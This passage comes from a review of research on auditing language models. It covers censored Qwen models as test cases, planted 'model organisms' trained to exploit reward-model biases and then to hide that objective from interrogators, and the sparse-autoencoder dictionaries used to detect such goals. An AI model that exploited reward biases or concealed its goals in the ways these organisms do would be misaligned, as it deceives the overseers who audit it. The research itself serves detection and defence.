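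The team still needed a known answer. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects, choosing those that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered least accurately. They then asked GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the answers and another model confirmed it. This gave them more than 1,500 facts to check two Qwen models against.

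One test confirmed that the models had learned more facts than their answers usually included. The team fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model, which has 8 billion parameters, on examples of honesty. Across ten answers to each question, the share of facts it gave rose from 26% to 73%. The examples had nothing to do with China, so the model couldn't have learned those facts from them.

Only some methods from work on model organisms carried over. Giving the model raw text to continue, the best addition to plain chat in AuditBench, was among the best methods here too. But letting the model write the user's side of the conversation, which came second in AuditBench, made the Qwen models less honest than with no intervention. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, while the larger one went on to answer the question itself and was still censored. A team relying only on AuditBench would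 have expected this method to work.

The simplest method of detecting falsehoods was again hard to beat. Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model judged this nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Linear probes trained on instructions to be accurate or inaccurate did almost as well on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. This is encouraging for probes because nobody had planted the falsehoods they were tested on. However, the team had chosen the layer and the instructions partly by their results on ten similar questions, so the test wasn't entirely independent of the probes' design.

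SAEs gave no clear benefit. The team excluded words related to China when it labelled the latents, so that the dictionary couldn't succeed through keyword search. Most of the remaining latents responded to the words in the input.

Censored models are natural only in the sense that no auditor chose how they were built. Their developers deliberately trained them to avoid certain subjects, perhaps with fairly narrow data, so they may also carry traces of that training. They test a particular kind of concealment, in which the auditor already knows the sensitive subjects and can look up the truth. The labels come from comparing answers with outside facts, so they don't establish what the model believed when it gave each answer, which a strict test of lie detection would require. Good results here are useful evidence that a probe can spot falsehoods, but detecting a hidden goal is a different task.

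### Why researchers still need planted answers

Natural cases can't replace planted ones, because an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find. Even tests on the censored models required an outside source of truth, and no such source exists for a goal that only the model could reveal. Planting also lets researchers change one thing at a time. The July study could show how much recipes matter only because it gave many models the same quirk.

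Failures on planted behaviours can be more informative than successes. In the invented example, a tool that can detect goals fails 10% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. After a failure,

chance that the tool detects goals = 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.17 ≈ 18%

A success raises the estimate from 30% to 33%, and a failure lowers it to 18%. If a tool can't find a behaviour that training has made unnaturally prominent, it probably won't find a subtler one. The tools that struggled to highlight a trigger already present in the image are an example.

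This reasoning assumes that a good tool would nearly always pass, which may not be true if the organism is damaged. If damage made a tool that detects goals fail 20% of the time, as often as a useless one, a failure would leave the estimate unchanged at 30%. Someone who tried the logit lens only on the car-buying organisms as first released could have underrated it for this reason. Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how strongly a failure on their 12 trojans should count against a tool.

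Cloud and Slocum give further reasons to keep using narrow fine-tuning. Some deployed models are narrow fine-tunes, since companies let customers train their own versions, and an auditor of such a model should look for the traces that this training leaves. A good theory can also justify extending a result to other kinds of training, as they think it does for the transfer of preferences through unrelated data. Finally, a scheming model might think about its scheme even when it is irrelevant, and in that case a model organism whose goal shows up everywhere would be realistic.

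The last possibility is speculative, and a developer shouldn't rely on a dangerous model being so easy to interpret. But it means the marks of narrow fine-tuning aren't automatically a flaw. Whether they are depends on the model an auditor expects to face, so a tool's results are most useful when they cover organisms with both strong and weak marks, and at least one model that nobody built as a test.

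## Released models, dictionaries and code

Few teams could build many kinds of model organism and train a sparse dictionary for each on their own, so most depend on what others release. Released code also lets outsiders catch mistakes, such as the wrongly set threshold in the best-known lie-detection probe.

### What a dictionary costs to train and to use

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a large public suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The team first ran the models on billions of tokens and saved the activations. Each residual-stream vector in the 9-billion-parameter model has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so the vectors for 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes per layer. The project stored about 22 petabytes in total and used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

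Someone who downloads a finished dictionary avoids all this. To read the latents for one token, they multiply its activation vector by the encoder matrix. With a vector of 3,584 entries and 131,072 latents, that takes about 470 million multiplications. Running the model takes roughly 9 billion per token, so the dictionary adds about 5% to the computation.

Using a model organism also takes much less work than building one. Builders can share each one as an adapter, a small set of weight changes that others add to a public model.

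Training dictionaries may also come to require less compute. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple map between the activations of a small and a large model and used it to convert the small model's SAE. Starting from the converted SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for the large model.

### The main public resources

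| Suite | Released | Models | Layers | Latents per SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All; three for the 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Goodfire's SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One for each model | 65,536 for the 70B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
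| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and Llama Scope contains 256. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the second Gemma suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The suite covers both the base models and their chat versions. The team had shifted away from SAE research but still hoped the suite would be useful to others, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

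Goodfire, an interpretability company, covered only one layer of each model, but one of the models is by far the largest in the table. It trained the SAEs on a million real chatbot conversations, according to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. Some were dead (never active), and others represented harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. Removing the harmful-content latents is a drawback for auditors, who may be looking for them.

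Two shared tools make the dictionaries easier to use. SAELens is a software library for training and loading SAEs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) used GPT-2 dictionaries from SAELens and Gemma dictionaries from Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia is a website that shows the texts on which each latent is most active and an automatically written label. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a tampered SAE can change the output of an otherwise untouched model, so users have to trust whoever supplies a dictionary.

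### From a released organism to an outside study

The model organism in the original auditing game was a version of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication built on Llama 3.3 70B, together with its training data. They reused the original synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, which is easier to run with public software. For each prompt, they sampled several replies, counted how many of the invented biases each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. The model also exploited biases that the team had left out of the DPO training. Training the model to imitate high-scoring replies generalised less well.

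Another round of DPO taught the model to hide its objective. An automated interrogator easily obtained confessions before this round but almost never did afterwards, even when it was given the objective or wrote the start of the model's reply. Asking the model to write the user's messages or to describe the assistant in the third person also stopped working. Both techniques had revealed information about the original organism's biases, so the replication is a harder target for black-box methods.

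The team then tried Goodfire's SAE. They summed each latent's activity on the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the 20 most active latents. One of them, number 30277, was also active on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote.

The SAE in the original game was trained on those documents, but Goodfire's was not. This is some evidence that a general-purpose dictionary can represent a planted goal. However, in ordinary Llama, latent 30277 responds mainly to chemistry and technology, with some text about machine learning, so an auditor reading its label might well have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped anyone win.

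The release also included 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompt, one concealing the objective and one confessing it. An independent researcher used them to look for latents linked to concealment:

1. Take the final reply from each conversation, without the messages before it.
2. Run it through the organism and record the activations at layer 50.
3. Average the activations over the tokens and pass the average through Goodfire's SAE.
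4. Test each of the 65,536 latents for a difference between concealing and confessing replies.

At a 5% significance threshold, about 3,300 of the 65,536 latents would pass by chance, so the researcher divided the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.76 in a million. Forty-three latents passed, all more active on concealing replies. One responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question. The analysis took 30 to 40 minutes on one rented GPU.

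The researcher ran three controls. Pairs that differed in whether the model exploited a bias, but not in whether it hid its goal, produced no such difference. The effect also disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation. The third control ran the same replies through the original Llama. These are the differences for four latents, the last of which was not among the 43:

| Latent | Difference in the organism | Difference in the original Llama |
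| --- | --- | --- |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Training apparently created or strengthened the first three differences, while the fourth existed before training. The researcher notes that the results are correlations from one layer of one model organism, and that no experiment changed the latents to test whether behaviour would change too.

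The model organism was also reading finished replies rather than deciding whether to conceal anything. Confessions mention reward models and most concealing replies don't, so a simple text classifier could probably separate them too, though the study didn't try one.

Reply length may also have affected the result. The published code seems to include the start-of-text marker when it averages activations across tokens. In Llama models this marker has the same very large activations in every text. If one of them is 500 and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is 5 for a 100-token reply and 2.5 for a 200-token one. Latents could therefore differ only because confessions are longer or shorter. This would explain why the effect vanished for whole conversations, where both versions share most of their text. It doesn't easily explain latent 33404, which showed no difference in the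 original Llama on the same replies. Because the data and code are public, anyone can repeat the analysis without the marker.

### Do dictionaries still fit after fine-tuning?

Both of these analyses applied a dictionary to a fine-tuned version of the model it was made for, as AuditBench did. Dictionaries usually transfer well, judging by how accurately they reconstruct activations. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted reconstructions into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs from the base model harmed its predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports similar results for several other models, but a failure on the first-generation Gemma 2B. Adapting a dictionary can take little data. For Mistral 7B, 5 million chat activations were enough to make a base-model SAE competitive with one trained from scratch on 800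 million tokens. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), dictionaries also transferred to the chat version of a diffusion language model, except at the deepest layer.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions. The base SAEs reconstructed chat activations only about 7–9% less well. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed most, just 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. In Gemma 2 2B, only five of the 64 latents that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones were the same in both versions. A label written for the base model can therefore mislead someone auditing a fine-tuned one, and latent 30277 may be an example.

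A small change in the activations can alter the latents a lot. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 logic examples. At a late layer, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the Gemma Scope 2 latents had a similarity of only 0.557. When activations share one large component, their cosine similarity can stay high despite such changes. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, although their smaller components are orthogonal.

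Model diffing is meant to detect changes in latents, so Chopra's result doesn't show that the dictionary stopped working. Chopra also updated all the model's weights, while AuditBench and the replication used adapters, which may change the latents less.

Retraining a dictionary on the fine-tuned model doesn't always make it more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models reconstructed activations more accurately and with fewer active latents, but SAEs from the base models were far better at detecting AI-written text. Auditors should therefore test a dictionary on the task they need it for, as well as checking its reconstructions.

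### Massive activations

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading on the original model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that models produce in a few dimensions and often at the first token. In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, then

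unexplained share overall = (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

When a single direction accounts for 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that captures that direction fully but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs, for Qwen 2.5 7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

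They then checked released dictionaries by dividing the unexplained share outside this direction by the overall unexplained share:

| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

The high ratio for Qwen-Scope comes from extreme activations, which its developers filtered out during training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports this filtering but gives no cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The dictionaries therefore work largely as described on ordinary tokens, but users have to know which tokens to exclude.

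Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter most. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they remove each one. In five of the ten models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. An SAE can split the dominant direction among latents in many ways, and each training run finds a different split. The two Gemma 2 models didn't have this problem.

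Delisle and Tan correct the ranking for an existing dictionary by leaving out latents that point partly along the dominant direction. This excludes 1–4% of active latents, after which 78–96% of the top 50 recur between runs. The audits at OpenAI and Anthropic ranked latents by their change in activity, so this problem may have affected them less.

### Did the releases steer research?

AuditBench, the replication and the outside study all used Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lists only Goodfire's SAE release for this model. That SAE may have attracted researchers to the model, but the shared choice could also be a coincidence. The model was capable and had public weights, which was reason enough to choose it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used it for lie probes in early 2025, and their method doesn't need an SAE.

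The evidence is clearer that the dictionary determined which layer people studied. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the SAE at layer 50, the only layer Goodfire covered, but used layer 40 for steering and activation oracles. The outside researcher also used layer 50, and wrote that the experiment would have been impossible without the released model, data and tools. Chopra, another independent researcher, used nine SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 and labels from Neuronpedia, which one person could hardly have produced alone. The releases almost certainly made this research possible.

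The availability of dictionaries is only one influence on the choice of model. Szablewski and colleagues used OLMo 2 because they needed public training data, while Cooney and colleagues built their organisms on Qwen. This variety is useful because a quirk of one base model can distort every study that uses it. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to claim behaviours it doesn't have could mislead auditors in several projects. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their tools may perform differently on other models, and they also released versions of the AuditBench organisms based on Qwen 3 14B. Qwen-Scope doesn't cover that model, so auditors need another dictionary to use SAEs on these versions.

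There is little data on usage. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, secret knowledge in models and safer training, but gives no numbers. Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in autumn 2025 "by popular demand", in time for researchers to run extra experiments for conference reviewers. This is evidence of demand for the dictionary, but it doesn't show how many people used it or whether it changed their choice of model. A better test would compare how often researchers chose a model before and after its dictionary was released, relative to similar models without one.
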